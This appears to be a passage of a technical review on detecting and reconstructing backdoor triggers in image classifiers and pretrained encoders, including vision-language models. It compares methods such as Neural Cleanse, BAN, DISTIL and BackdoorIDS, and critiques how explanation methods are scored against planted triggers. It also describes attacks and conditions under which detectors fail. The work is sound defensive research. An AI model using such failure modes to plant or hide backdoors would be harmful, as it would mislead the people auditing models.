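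On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE correctly classified 98% of networks as clean or backdoored when the attack was BadNets, 93% when it was an image filter, 93% for WaNet and 95% for triggers that differ from image to image. K-Arm, which searches for pixel patterns, scored 100% on BadNets but 50% on the filter, because it missed all 20 backdoored networks. But FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65% when the attacker trained the network to mix trigger features with ordinary ones. This training also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

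*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods on the same CIFAR-10 networks. Unicorn extends the search to other representations of the image, and BTI-DBF separates the features that support correct answers from the rest before reconstructing a trigger. BAN, the paper's own method, changes the network's weights slightly to cause errors and checks whether the errors concentrate in one class. The table shows how many networks each method flagged across three architectures combined, out of 60 in each row.

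| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF (repaired) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware (varies by image) | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Bpp (reduces colour depth) | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse never flagged a clean network and was better than FeatureRE, Unicorn and BTI-DBF at detecting BadNets, but it missed almost all the input-aware and Bpp triggers. The later methods detected far more of those but also raised false alarms, with Unicorn flagging a third of the clean networks. Neural Cleanse also caught 59 of the 60 Blend networks, although that trigger covers the whole image. A small part of the blended picture may be enough to activate the backdoor, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' masks.

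BTI-DBF's original objective did not penalize the size of its feature mask, so the mask could grow to include nearly every feature, leaving almost none to represent the backdoor. On ResNet-18, the original method detected 5 of 20 BadNets networks and none of the 20 Blend networks. With a size penalty, it detected 18 of the BadNets networks and all 20 Blend networks.

BAN is the most accurate method in the table, but it can only suggest the target class and doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

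### Small patterns that force a class in clean networks

Neural Cleanse compares classes within a network because clean networks can also have patterns that force a class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a small patch that makes a clean ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) also reports that clean networks have class-wide patterns that work like triggers.

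Such patterns can mislead the outlier test. It flags a clean network if one class is much easier to force than the others, and it may miss a planted trigger if many classes are easy to force. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that a false alarm is still useful because the flagged class really is more vulnerable. That is reasonable if the goal is a secure network, but a false alarm misleads anyone trying to find out whether someone tampered with the network.

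Success rates don't always separate backdoored models from clean ones either. Reese and colleagues report that adversarial patches can work more than 50% of the time on clean object detectors, while the triggers that ODSCAN recovered from backdoored ones often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also measures how confidently the detector labels each object. Its average accuracy was 94% on 594 detectors, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

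### Inversion from one clean image

With only one clean image, a search for a pattern usually finds adversarial noise instead of the trigger. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) presents SmoothInv, which tries to prevent this by making the network less sensitive to tiny changes. SmoothInv makes 40 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and averages the network's outputs. It then changes the image step by step to raise the averaged probability of the target class. Adversarial noise tends to stop working when random noise is added to it, so the search should instead find a trigger that still works through the noise.

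SmoothInv limits only the total change to the image and uses no mask or size penalty. Sun and Kolter recovered a pattern from one image and applied it to other images, repeating this for ten starting images per network. They gave every method the correct target class. The results below are average success rates in percent.

| Backdoored network | Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | Same search without smoothing | SmoothInv |
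|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon on the main object | 100.0 | 12.2 | 36.0 | 88.0 |
| Coloured square, random position | 54.0 | 16.0 | 54.0 | 88.2 |
| Nine-pixel pattern | 99.3 | 0.0 | 84.1 | 99.5 |
| Single pixel | 79.7 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 99.5 |

Neural Cleanse does badly here, but Wang, Yao and colleagues designed it to use many images. SmoothInv's patterns also partly resembled the planted triggers. For the nine-pixel and single-pixel triggers, they had high-contrast pixels in the correct corner, and for the polygon, they had a patch of the right colour on the main object.

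Sun and Kolter distinguish a successful recovered trigger, which forces the target class, from a faithful one, which looks like the planted trigger. The table shows why the two can differ. For the coloured square, SmoothInv's pattern worked much more often than the planted trigger, so it can't simply be a copy. The unsmoothed search's patterns also worked at least as often as the planted trigger on two of the four networks, although that search has no protection against adversarial noise.

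Patterns for the target class also worked on other images, while patterns for ordinary classes mostly did not. This difference could help identify backdoored networks, but Sun and Kolter left a detection test for future work.

### Inversion with a diffusion model

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) generates candidate triggers without any clean images. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. At each of 50 steps, DISTIL adjusts the picture to make the suspect network favour a target class over a source class. It also adds fresh noise to discourage adversarial patterns. The finished picture becomes a candidate trigger if the network assigns it to the target class with enough confidence, for example 95%.

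DISTIL then adds the candidate trigger to images of the source class and measures how far the network's probabilities shift towards the target class. A large shift suggests a backdoor. This scoring step uses held-out images, so the claim that the method needs no clean data applies only to generating the trigger.

DISTIL's average accuracy in telling clean networks from backdoored ones was 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a collection covering many kinds of attack, and 81.4% on image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. On TrojAI object detectors it was 63.7%, compared with 51.1% for Neural Cleanse. In the DISTIL tests, Neural Cleanse scored 76.4% for BadNets on CIFAR-10, lower than in Xu and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different networks, and each was presenting a rival to Neural Cleanse.

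DISTIL's advantage over older methods is small for patch triggers, which are common in the TrojAI classifiers. K-Arm beat DISTIL in three of the six TrojAI rounds and averaged about 80% over all six. The diffusion model seems to help, because replacing it with a direct search over pixels lowered DISTIL's accuracy from 84.6% to 60.5% in one round.

A method can also flag a backdoored network because of a pattern it found for the wrong class, so correct detection alone does not show that the recovered pattern belongs to the backdoor. On GTSRB networks, DISTIL identified the correct target class in about 72% of cases, although its detection accuracy was close to 89%. Neural Cleanse identified the correct class in about 42%.

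The diffusion model restricts the search to pictures that resemble its training data. This makes the recovered triggers clearer to people, but some of that clarity may come from the diffusion model rather than the suspect network. Smoothness penalties on masks raise the same concern.

### Working triggers and planted triggers

A pattern that activates a backdoor does not have to resemble the planted trigger. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun and Agarwal (2020) created working triggers without knowing the original. They generated adversarial images against a smoothed version of the network, and a person then picked out colours or cropped parts of those images to use as new triggers.

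In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the way a network maps many different images to similar deep features. They measured how the planted trigger shifts those features on average, then searched for changes to clean images that produced the target class and shifted the features in the same direction. These changes often still worked after a repair had disabled the planted trigger. On CIFAR-10 networks repaired with BAN, the planted trigger succeeded 8% to 21% of the time, while these changes succeeded 74% to 87% of the time.

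Each of these alternatives is specific to one image, so they are not the class-wide patterns that Neural Cleanse looks for. Abad, Franch and colleagues warn that reaching the target class doesn't prove that a pattern used the backdoor, because it may be an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Their feature direction is meant to rule this out, but calculating it requires the planted trigger, which an auditor doesn't have. Their main results don't include the same search on clean networks, which would show how often it succeeds without a backdoor.

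This looseness helps the search for a trigger, because gradient descent can move towards a trigger if rough versions of it already have some effect. An attacker can remove that help. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes two attacks, GRASP and BELT, that keep the planted trigger effective while making nearby variants less effective. If a backdoor responded only to its exact trigger, finding that trigger would give the auditor a precise explanation, but the search would be less likely to find it.

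A recovered pattern can be a good explanation of the network even if it doesn't match the planted trigger. If the network learned to respond to only part of a white square, a pattern showing just that part describes the network better than the attacker's full square. In the Trojan networks, however, the recovered pattern affected mostly different neurons from the planted trigger, so it doesn't help much in explaining how that trigger works.

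The recovered pattern also differs from a cognitive pattern in that it shows what could force a class on many images, not why the network gave a particular image its label. An auditor who uses it to look for past attacks may miss them. Wang, Yao and colleagues built a filter that rejects inputs that strongly activate the neurons associated with the recovered pattern. At a 5% false alarm rate, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the BadNets networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan networks.

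## Masking pretrained image encoders step by step

Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern per class, but many image models have no classes. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Other software uses the embedding to classify the picture, caption it or answer questions about it. Training a large encoder is expensive, so most developers download one that someone else trained, and a backdoor in that encoder can affect every system built on it.

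*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggered images by hiding more and more of an image and tracking how its embedding changes. Unlike Cognitive Distillation, which came from a different group, it doesn't search for a smallest pattern. It needs only the image and the encoder's output, not gradients, class labels or clean images for comparison.

### Attention hijacking and attention restoration

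Many recent encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, attention weights set how much information each token takes from the others. An extra summary token gathers information from the whole image.

Huang, Li and colleagues claim that in a triggered image, almost all attention goes to the trigger, which they call attention hijacking. If they are right, masking the ordinary content should barely change the embedding. Once the masking covers roughly half of the trigger, the backdoor stops working. Attention then returns to the ordinary content that is still visible, which they call attention restoration, and the embedding changes abruptly. In a clean image, attention is more spread out, so the embedding should change gradually.

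The direct evidence for this claim is a few attention maps and plots of embeddings from example images. The detector measures only embeddings, and it also works on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have no attention layers. Its success therefore supports the prediction of an abrupt change more than the attention-based explanation.

### The procedure

BackdoorIDS processes each image in six steps:

1. Divide the image into a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches.
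2. Hide the patches one at a time in random order, saving a copy of the image after each step. Keep only the first three-quarters of this sequence, because even a clean image's embedding changes abruptly when almost nothing is left.
3. Run the encoder on every copy to get a path of embeddings.
4. Calculate the average distance between the first five embeddings. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.
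5. Multiply this average by a scaling factor s to get a radius. Huang, Li and colleagues use s = 5 for the smaller ResNets and s = 50 for large pretrained encoders.
6. Group the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that links points lying within the radius of each other. Flag the image if there is more than one group.

The table shows a made-up example with ten embeddings and s = 5. The embeddings lie on a line so that the distances are easy to read.

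| Patches hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Triggered image | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first five embeddings of the clean image are 2 apart on average, so the radius is 10 and all ten embeddings form one group. For the triggered image, the average distance is 0.2 and the radius is 1. The jump from 0.5 to 6 is larger than this radius, so the embeddings form two groups and the method flags the image.

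The slow start matters as much as the jump. A jump of 5.5 would not have split the clean path, because its radius is 10. If the first few patches hidden in a clean photograph are plain sky, its embedding may barely move at first, and an ordinary change later could then split the path. This may cause some of the method's false alarms. Using more than five embeddings to set the radius reduced false alarms sharply and detection only slightly, which fits this explanation.

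### Results on five encoders

Huang, Li and colleagues tested the method on five backdoored encoders, with triggers on 5% of the test images. BadEncoder and Drupe use a white square in the corner, and Drupe also makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. BadCLIP adds an optimised patch that makes CLIP choose "banana". BadVision spreads a faint trigger over the whole image, which makes LLaVA-1.5, an image question-answering model, describe a plane.

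The two other detectors are PatchProcessing, which drops or shuffles patches and checks whether the label changes, and DeDe, which trains a decoder to reconstruct images from their embeddings and checks for large errors. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered images caught, then the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Attack and encoder | Share of image covered by trigger | BackdoorIDS | PatchProcessing | DeDe |
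|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 10% | 95.8 / 17.4 | 84.3 / 22.7 | 89.0 / 18.5 |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 10% | 82.8 / 19.2 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 69.9 / 20.9 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 2% | 93.1 / 28.4 | 63.1 / 31.8 | 70.2 / 25.3 |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 2% | 95.8 / 25.8 | 83.0 / 26.8 | 55.1 / 28.0 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5's encoder | 100% | 97.0 / 23.8 | 41.0 / 27.5 | 7.0 / 29.7 |

BackdoorIDS caught the most triggered images in every row, including those with a whole-image trigger. But it also flagged between 17% and 28% of clean images, so most of the images it flagged were clean. In a breakdown of the Drupe results, about four in five flagged images were clean (2,138 clean and 523 triggered). If a system rejected every flagged image and counted each rejection as an error, its accuracy on clean images would fall from 75% to 56%.

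BackdoorIDS missed 109 triggered images on Drupe, but some of these misses were harmless. Only 49% of the missed images were assigned to the target class, compared with 90% of the ones it caught.

A coarser grid reduces false alarms but also detects fewer triggers. With 8 by 8 patches on the BadCLIP vision transformer, the false alarm rate fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, and the detection rate fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. If 5% of images carried triggers, the share of flagged images that carry a trigger would rise from about 16% to about 41%.

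Detection rates varied by less than two percentage points across ten random masking orders, although the method may not have flagged the same images each time. Image quality mattered more, and detection failed completely when Huang, Li and colleagues compressed the BadCLIP images to a JPEG quality below 40.

All five encoders had backdoors, so the results don't show how many images the method would flag with a clean encoder. The results for the mask-size rule have the same limitation.

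### When the output changes and which region is enough

A Cognitive Distillation mask shows a region of the image that is roughly enough to preserve the output, while a BackdoorIDS path shows how much of the image can be masked, in one random order, before the output changes abruptly.

Random masking hides, on average, the same share of the trigger as of the whole image. The point at which a trigger fails therefore depends on how much of it can be hidden before it stops working. A trigger that fails when half of it is missing should fail about halfway along the path, whether it covers 2% of the image or all of it. This helps explain why the method can detect a whole-image trigger, for which an optimised mask might show only scattered pixels.

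BackdoorIDS outputs only "clean" or "backdoor", so it doesn't locate the trigger. However, the patch hidden just before the embedding jumps probably belongs to the trigger, though most of the patches hidden earlier may not. An analyst could repeat the masking in many random orders and look for patches that were usually hidden when the embedding jumped. Huang, Li and colleagues don't test this, and it would not help with a trigger that covers the whole image.

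Attention weights can locate some triggers directly. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the adapter of models such as LLaVA. The adapter is a small component that converts the encoder's output into tokens for the language model. In triggered inputs, some image tokens drew attention away from the user's text, and these tokens were at the trigger's position.

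To check that these tokens caused the behaviour, Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed them partway through the language model. On a question-answering dataset, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for both a patch and a blended trigger, while removing 90% of the image tokens at random left it at 100%. Spreading attention evenly over all image tokens also disabled the backdoor, even though the trigger was still intact in the image. The same pattern can therefore be enough to activate a backdoor in one model but not in another that differs only in how it distributes attention.

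BackdoorIDS would probably miss these backdoors. Only the adapter was poisoned, so the encoder should produce ordinary embeddings for triggered images.

### Triggers that masking misses

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, later retested BackdoorIDS on vision transformers with more kinds of attack. It still caught at least 93% of triggered images for BadCLIP, BadVision, BadEncoder and Drupe, but it did much worse on these four attacks:

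| Attack | Triggered images caught (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended-Optimized (optimised whole-image trigger) | 45.0 | 12.8 |
| Label-Consistent (clean-label attack) | 14.6 | 25.5 |
| TrojViT (backdoor in the final classification layer) | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Low-Frequency (trigger in the frequency spectrum) | 0.0 | 26.0 |

TrojViT leaves the encoder unchanged, so the backdoor doesn't affect the embedding. For Low-Frequency, Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that triggered and clean images have nearly indistinguishable embeddings. But if both kinds of image behaved alike under masking, the method should flag about 26% of each. Since it flagged no triggered images, their embeddings must change differently under masking, in a way that the rule doesn't count as suspicious. The trigger might keep working until the end of the masked sequence, or stop working so early that the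 first embeddings are already far apart.

The same experiments also complicate the claim about attention. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which gather information separately. Nearly all heads concentrated on the trigger when it was the BadCLIP patch, but with BadVision's whole-image trigger, some heads spread their attention widely while others focused on a few image patches.

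DetectViT scores these two effects separately. The score for overlap between heads detected every BadCLIP image and no BadVision images. The score for how unevenly the heads concentrate detected 96% of the BadVision images. Attention hijacking therefore takes at least two forms. Trigger size doesn't determine which one occurs, because Drupe uses a patch and yet the unevenness score detected almost all of its triggered images.

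### Whether a small trigger has a simple mechanism

It is tempting to assume that a small trigger works through a simple mechanism inside the network. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, provide a way to test this. They studied vision transformers with backdoors that used patches, a blended cartoon, warps and other subtle changes. For each layer they calculated

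r = average of (a_triggered − a_clean)

where a_clean and a_triggered are the layer's internal values for the same image without and with the trigger. The result r is a direction in the space of internal values, and it describes how the trigger shifts them on average.

Such an average can be computed whether or not it controls the backdoor, so they tested its effect. In 33 models whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time, adding r to the tokens of clean images caused an average of 93.7% of them to be classified as the target class. Subtracting r from triggered images restored the correct label for only 53.8%.

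They also removed the direction permanently by changing the weights:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

When r has length 1, this removes any component along r from the layer's output. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, which still succeeded more than half the time in one model.

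A single direction could therefore control most of the backdoors, whether the trigger was a small patch or a warp of the whole image. By this measure, small triggers don't have simpler mechanisms than large ones.

However, the direction isn't always specific to the trigger. In one CIFAR-100 model with a TrojanNN patch, removing the direction cut accuracy on genuine target-class images from 90% to zero. This loss barely affected overall accuracy because the target class is only one of 100. The edit seems to have removed the model's ability to recognise the target class along with the backdoor.

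Information about the two kinds of trigger also moves through the layers differently. Karayalçin and colleagues changed only the summary token to find where it begins to carry the trigger. This happened in the middle layers for subtle triggers such as warps and later for fixed patches, sometimes only in the last few layers. They suggest that each token can detect a subtle change on its own, whereas the network has to recognise a patch at a particular position and then pass that information on.

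He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, found a compatible pattern. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads in the last layer, while whole-image triggers mainly affected the components that process each token separately, across several late layers. In this respect, the small trigger had a more concentrated mechanism. But some heads in the last layer kept their normal roles, such as representing colour or location, which suggests that a patch doesn't always change the role of every head.

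Abad, Franch and colleagues found that other patterns can shift the internal values in the same way, so finding the direction would not identify the planted trigger either.

The main limitation for auditing is that calculating r requires pairs of images with and without the trigger, so the auditor must already know the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither the trigger nor any images. They looked for a class whose output direction is unusually prominent in the weights of the early layers. This worked well for two subtle attacks, WaNet and Bpp, was borderline for a third, SSBA, and failed on patch triggers.

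## Planted triggers as a test of explanation methods

A researcher who plants a trigger knows what caused the network's output, and can check whether an explanation method finds it. For example, when a yellow square changes the label from "harvester" to "tench", the square seems to be the correct explanation. Explanations of ordinary decisions are much harder to check. If a saliency map, a heat map of each pixel's importance, highlights the horse in a photograph, nobody knows whether the network used the horse.

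### Seven methods and 36 backdoored networks

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers with VGG-16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet architectures. Half of the networks had one target class, and their trigger was a grey-scale square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. The researchers added the triggers to 100 test images and ran seven explanation methods on those that the networks misclassified.

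To turn each saliency map into a region, they detected the edges of its bright areas and drew the smallest rectangle around them. Let B be the box around the trigger and B′ the box from the explanation. The first measure is their overlap, also known as intersection over union:

overlap = area of (B ∩ B′) / area of (B ∪ B′)

For the second measure, Lin and colleagues replaced the pixels inside B′ with those of the original image. If x is the original image and x̂ the restored one, the recovering rate is the share of N restored images that get their correct label y again:

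recovering rate = (1/N) Σ [F(x̂) = y]

F is the network's label, and the bracket counts as 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The third measure is the recovering difference:

recovering difference = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖₀ / ‖x‖₀

‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero values, so this is roughly the share of the image that still differs from the original, and lower is better. Because the experimenter has the original image, these two measures don't need an artificial replacement value.

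A small example shows why one measure isn't enough. Suppose the trigger is a square of 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 pixels.

- A box of the same size, shifted 10 pixels sideways, shares 200 pixels with the trigger. The two boxes cover 600 pixels together, so the overlap is 0.33.
- A box of 40 by 40 pixels that contains the whole trigger has an overlap of 400/1,600, or 0.25.
- A box of 10 by 10 pixels inside the trigger has an overlap of 100/400, also 0.25.

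The last two boxes have the same overlap, but restoring the large one removes the whole trigger, while restoring the small one leaves 300 of the trigger's pixels in place. The other two measures don't penalize oversized boxes, so a box around the entire image would score perfectly on both, although it explains nothing.

### Results by trigger size and architecture

The table gives averages for the 18 networks with a single target class. The last three columns show the recovering rate in percent for each trigger width.

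| Method | How it scores pixels | Overlap | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Effect of a tiny change in each pixel | 0.46 | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, ignoring negative signals | 0.49 | 80 | 71 | 68 |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map from the last convolutional layer | 0.31 | 67 | 64 | 47 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the previous two | 0.51 | 76 | 75 | 70 |
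| Occlusion | Effect of covering the image with a sliding window | 0.37 | 82 | 45 | 48 |
| Feature ablation | Effect of altering fixed groups of pixels | 0.40 | 80 | 72 | 61 |
| LIME | Linear model fitted to altered copies | 0.43 | 94 | 84 | 67 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME, of the seven methods, can uncover an entire trigger, but the averages support a weaker claim. LIME restored the most labels for small and medium triggers, while plain gradients, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM all restored more for the largest ones. LIME also ranked only fourth on overlap.

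LIME's boxes were probably often too large. In the networks with eight target classes and triggers of different shapes, its overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18, but restoring its boxes brought back the correct label for 75% to 100% of images.

Grad-CAM made both kinds of error. For the smallest corner trigger in ResNet-50, its overlap was 0.16 and its recovering rate was 100%, because the region it highlighted covered the whole trigger and much else. For the medium corner trigger in VGG-16, its overlap was similar, at 0.17, but its recovering rate was 13%, because it highlighted only a small area inside the trigger.

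The architecture mattered about as much as the method. Grad-CAM's average recovering rate was 88% on ResNet-50, 52% on AlexNet and 39% on VGG-16, while plain gradients did best on AlexNet. As corner triggers in VGG-16 grew from 20 to 60 pixels wide, the recovering rate for gradients fell from 73% to 24%, because the map outlined the trigger's edges and missed its middle. Occlusion and feature ablation worked better on corner triggers than on randomly placed ones, since their fixed windows and groups may not line up with a trigger whose position varies.

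In one AlexNet example, the restored region covered nearly the whole trigger, but the few trigger pixels left over still produced the wrong label.

### Correcting the scores

The ranking depends heavily on how the researcher turns a saliency map into a region. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, identify three problems with the procedure above:

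1. It took absolute values of the gradients for some methods but not for others, although strongly negative values also mark influential pixels.
2. It used a fixed brightness threshold, which selects very different numbers of pixels from different maps.
3. It compared bounding boxes, which can contain many pixels that the map doesn't highlight.

Their version uses absolute values throughout, selects exactly as many top-scoring pixels as the trigger has, and compares those pixels directly with the trigger. If the trigger has M pixels and k of the selected pixels lie inside it, the overlap is k/(2M − k). For a nine-pixel trigger with six pixels found, that gives 6/12, or 0.5.

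Ya and colleagues compared the two procedures on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using two trigger patterns in either a fixed or a random position. LIME's overlap rose from 0.002–0.184 under the old procedure to 0.879–1.000 under the new one, and LIME moved from last or joint last place to first. The networks and triggers were the same both times, so the scoring alone caused the change. The second correction had the largest effect.

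In the new scores, plain gradients and guided backpropagation had identical overlaps, to three decimal places, in all eight tests. The two methods normally produce different maps, so the code may have computed the same map for both. Grad-CAM's overlap was close to zero throughout, perhaps because its map is too coarse for such small images.

### Networks that respond to other patterns

Even with better scoring, the test assumes that only the planted trigger activates the backdoor. But the Neural Cleanse experiments showed that other patterns can force the same class. Ya and colleagues ran 1,000 searches for such patterns on each of several backdoored networks. Many of the patterns they found were far from the planted trigger but forced the target class more strongly than it did.

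They then repeated the overlap test with three of these patterns per dataset, treating the new pattern as the right answer. On CIFAR-10, LIME's overlap fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.07 and 0.31. Ya and colleagues take the changed rankings as evidence that the original test is unreliable.

The drop may have other causes. LIME scores groups of neighbouring pixels, which suits a compact square better than an irregular pattern. An optimised pattern may also contain pixels that the network doesn't need, which a good explanation should leave out. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking from one trigger may not carry over to another, but it doesn't show which ranking is right.

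Their remedy is to train networks that respond as little as possible to anything except the planted trigger. They call this a generalisation-limited backdoor watermark. ("Watermark" here means a backdoor that the network's owner plants for a useful purpose.) The training minimises a sum of three parts:

loss on clean images + λ₃ × loss on images with the planted trigger + λ₄ × strength of the best alternative trigger

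The first part keeps ordinary labels correct, and the second makes the planted trigger force the target class. For the third, each training step searches for a small pattern that forces the target class but shares at most a fraction τ of its pixels with the planted trigger. The step then changes the network's weights so that this pattern no longer forces the target class. The constants λ₃ and λ₄ balance the parts.

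When the trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, 42% of the effective patterns that Neural Cleanse found in an ordinary backdoored network on CIFAR-10 overlapped the planted trigger by more than 0.3, compared with 100% in the restricted network. For two other search methods, the share rose from 19% to 83% and from 10% to 100%. A simpler way of restricting the network, which penalised alternative triggers according to their distance from the planted one, failed on CIFAR-10 because its search found only weak alternatives.

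The table shows each method's average rank, first on CIFAR-10 and then on GTSRB, where 1 is best.

| Method | Old scoring | New scoring | New scoring, other patterns | New scoring, restricted networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.25 / 6.50 | 1.00 / 1.25 | 2.00 / 3.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 / 2.50 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 1.67 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 / 2.25 | 3.00 / 2.75 | 2.00 / 1.33 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
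| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 / 3.75 | 4.50 / 5.00 | 5.67 / 6.00 | 5.00 / 6.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 / 3.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.67 / 4.00 | 4.50 / 4.00 |
| Gradients | 5.25 / 2.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.67 / 4.00 | 4.50 / 4.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 / 6.50 | 7.00 / 7.00 | 6.00 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 6.00 |

The restricted networks produce the same top three, in the same order, as ordinary networks with the new scoring. Correcting the scores changed the ranking far more than changing the networks did. Ya and colleagues also treat agreement between the two datasets as a sign of reliability, but two tests with the same bias would also agree.

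The special training lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.7% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 93.9% on GTSRB. Ya and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because these networks exist only to test explanation methods. However, a network that misclassifies about a fifth of clean images may process images differently from the networks that people want to explain.

### Whether the whole trigger is the right answer

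The training doesn't ensure that the network uses the whole trigger either. The search for alternatives covers only patterns that share at most a fraction τ of the planted trigger's pixels. If τ allows three of the nine pixels, the network could still respond to any four of them.

The masks from poisoned images suggested that networks often use only part of a trigger. Ya and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, an explanation showing just the part the network learned would be highly effective but get a low overlap score.

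A hypothetical network illustrates how each measure works in this case. The trigger is a block of nine white pixels in a 32 by 32 image, and the backdoor activates whenever any four or more of those pixels are present.

| Highlighted region | Overlap | Share of region inside the trigger | Does restoring it disable the backdoor? | Does pasting it onto another image activate the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
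| Four trigger pixels | 0.44 | 100% | No | Yes |
| Six trigger pixels | 0.67 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| All nine trigger pixels | 1.00 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Whole image | 0.01 | 1% | Yes | Yes |

The first row is a minimal pattern, because any four of the pixels are sufficient. It correctly shows what is enough to keep the output, but its overlap is only 0.44. Recall, the share of the trigger that the explanation found, would also be 0.44.

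The recovering rate doesn't solve the problem, because it tests whether the region is necessary. No set of four pixels is necessary here, since the other five keep the backdoor working. Disabling the backdoor takes at least six pixels. A method that searches for sufficient patterns, such as Cognitive Distillation, could therefore work perfectly and still have a recovering rate of zero. The AlexNet example, where leftover trigger pixels still produced the wrong label, suggests that this can happen in real networks.

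Precision, the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the trigger, doesn't penalise a region for covering only part of the trigger. A single trigger pixel would therefore have a precision of 100%, even though it can't activate the backdoor. Pasting the region onto clean images from other classes, as in the defence by Aseervatham and colleagues, directly tests whether the region is sufficient on its own. This test needs a limit on the region's size, because pasting the whole image would pass. The best way to evaluate a minimal pattern is probably to combine the pasting test with a pixel count, and to use precision to check that the pattern comes from the trigger.

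The new scoring can increase the penalty for partial answers. Suppose a different network uses only four particular pixels of a nine-pixel trigger, and a method ranks those four highest. The test still selects nine pixels. If the other five lie outside the trigger, the overlap is 4/(18 − 4), or 0.29, compared with 0.44 if the test selected only those four.

Whether the label changes is also a crude test. A finer one measures how much of the trigger's effect remains after the restoration:

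(s(x̂) − s(x)) / (s(x′) − s(x))

Here s is the logit of the target class, x′ is the triggered image, and x and x̂ are the original and restored images. If s is 2 for the original, 12 for the triggered image and 7 for the restored one, half of the trigger's effect remains. The same calculation is needed for the correct class, because the target class's logit can fall without the network predicting the correct label again.

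Overlap is useless for a trigger that covers the whole image, since a method that highlighted every pixel would score 1.00. Restoring a limited number of pixels is still informative, because it shows how quickly the explanation leads to pixels whose restoration weakens the trigger.

### Triggers that depend on the rest of the image

Most tests of this kind use BadNets-style patches, so a method's success may not carry over to other triggers, let alone to ordinary decisions. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) examined how much this matters. They made saliency maps with guided backpropagation, rescaled them to the range of normal pixel values and fed them back into the network, a ResNet-18, as if they were images.

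Each deep feature contributes its value, multiplied by a weight, to the logit of the predicted class. Zheng and colleagues compared these contributions for the map, c*, with those for the original image, c:

S = 1 − Σ|c* − c| / Σ|c|

Suppose two features contribute 4 and 2 for the original image. If they contribute 3 and 2 for the map, S is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, so the map nearly reproduces the decision. If they contribute −2 and −1, S is 1 − 9/6, or −0.5.

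Zheng and colleagues tested four attacks on CIFAR-10, all with success rates above 99%. For BadNets and Dynamic, most triggered images had scores above zero, so the content of the map was largely enough. For WaNet and the input-aware attack, most scores were below zero. They conclude that the first two triggers work independently of the surrounding image, while the other two depend on it.

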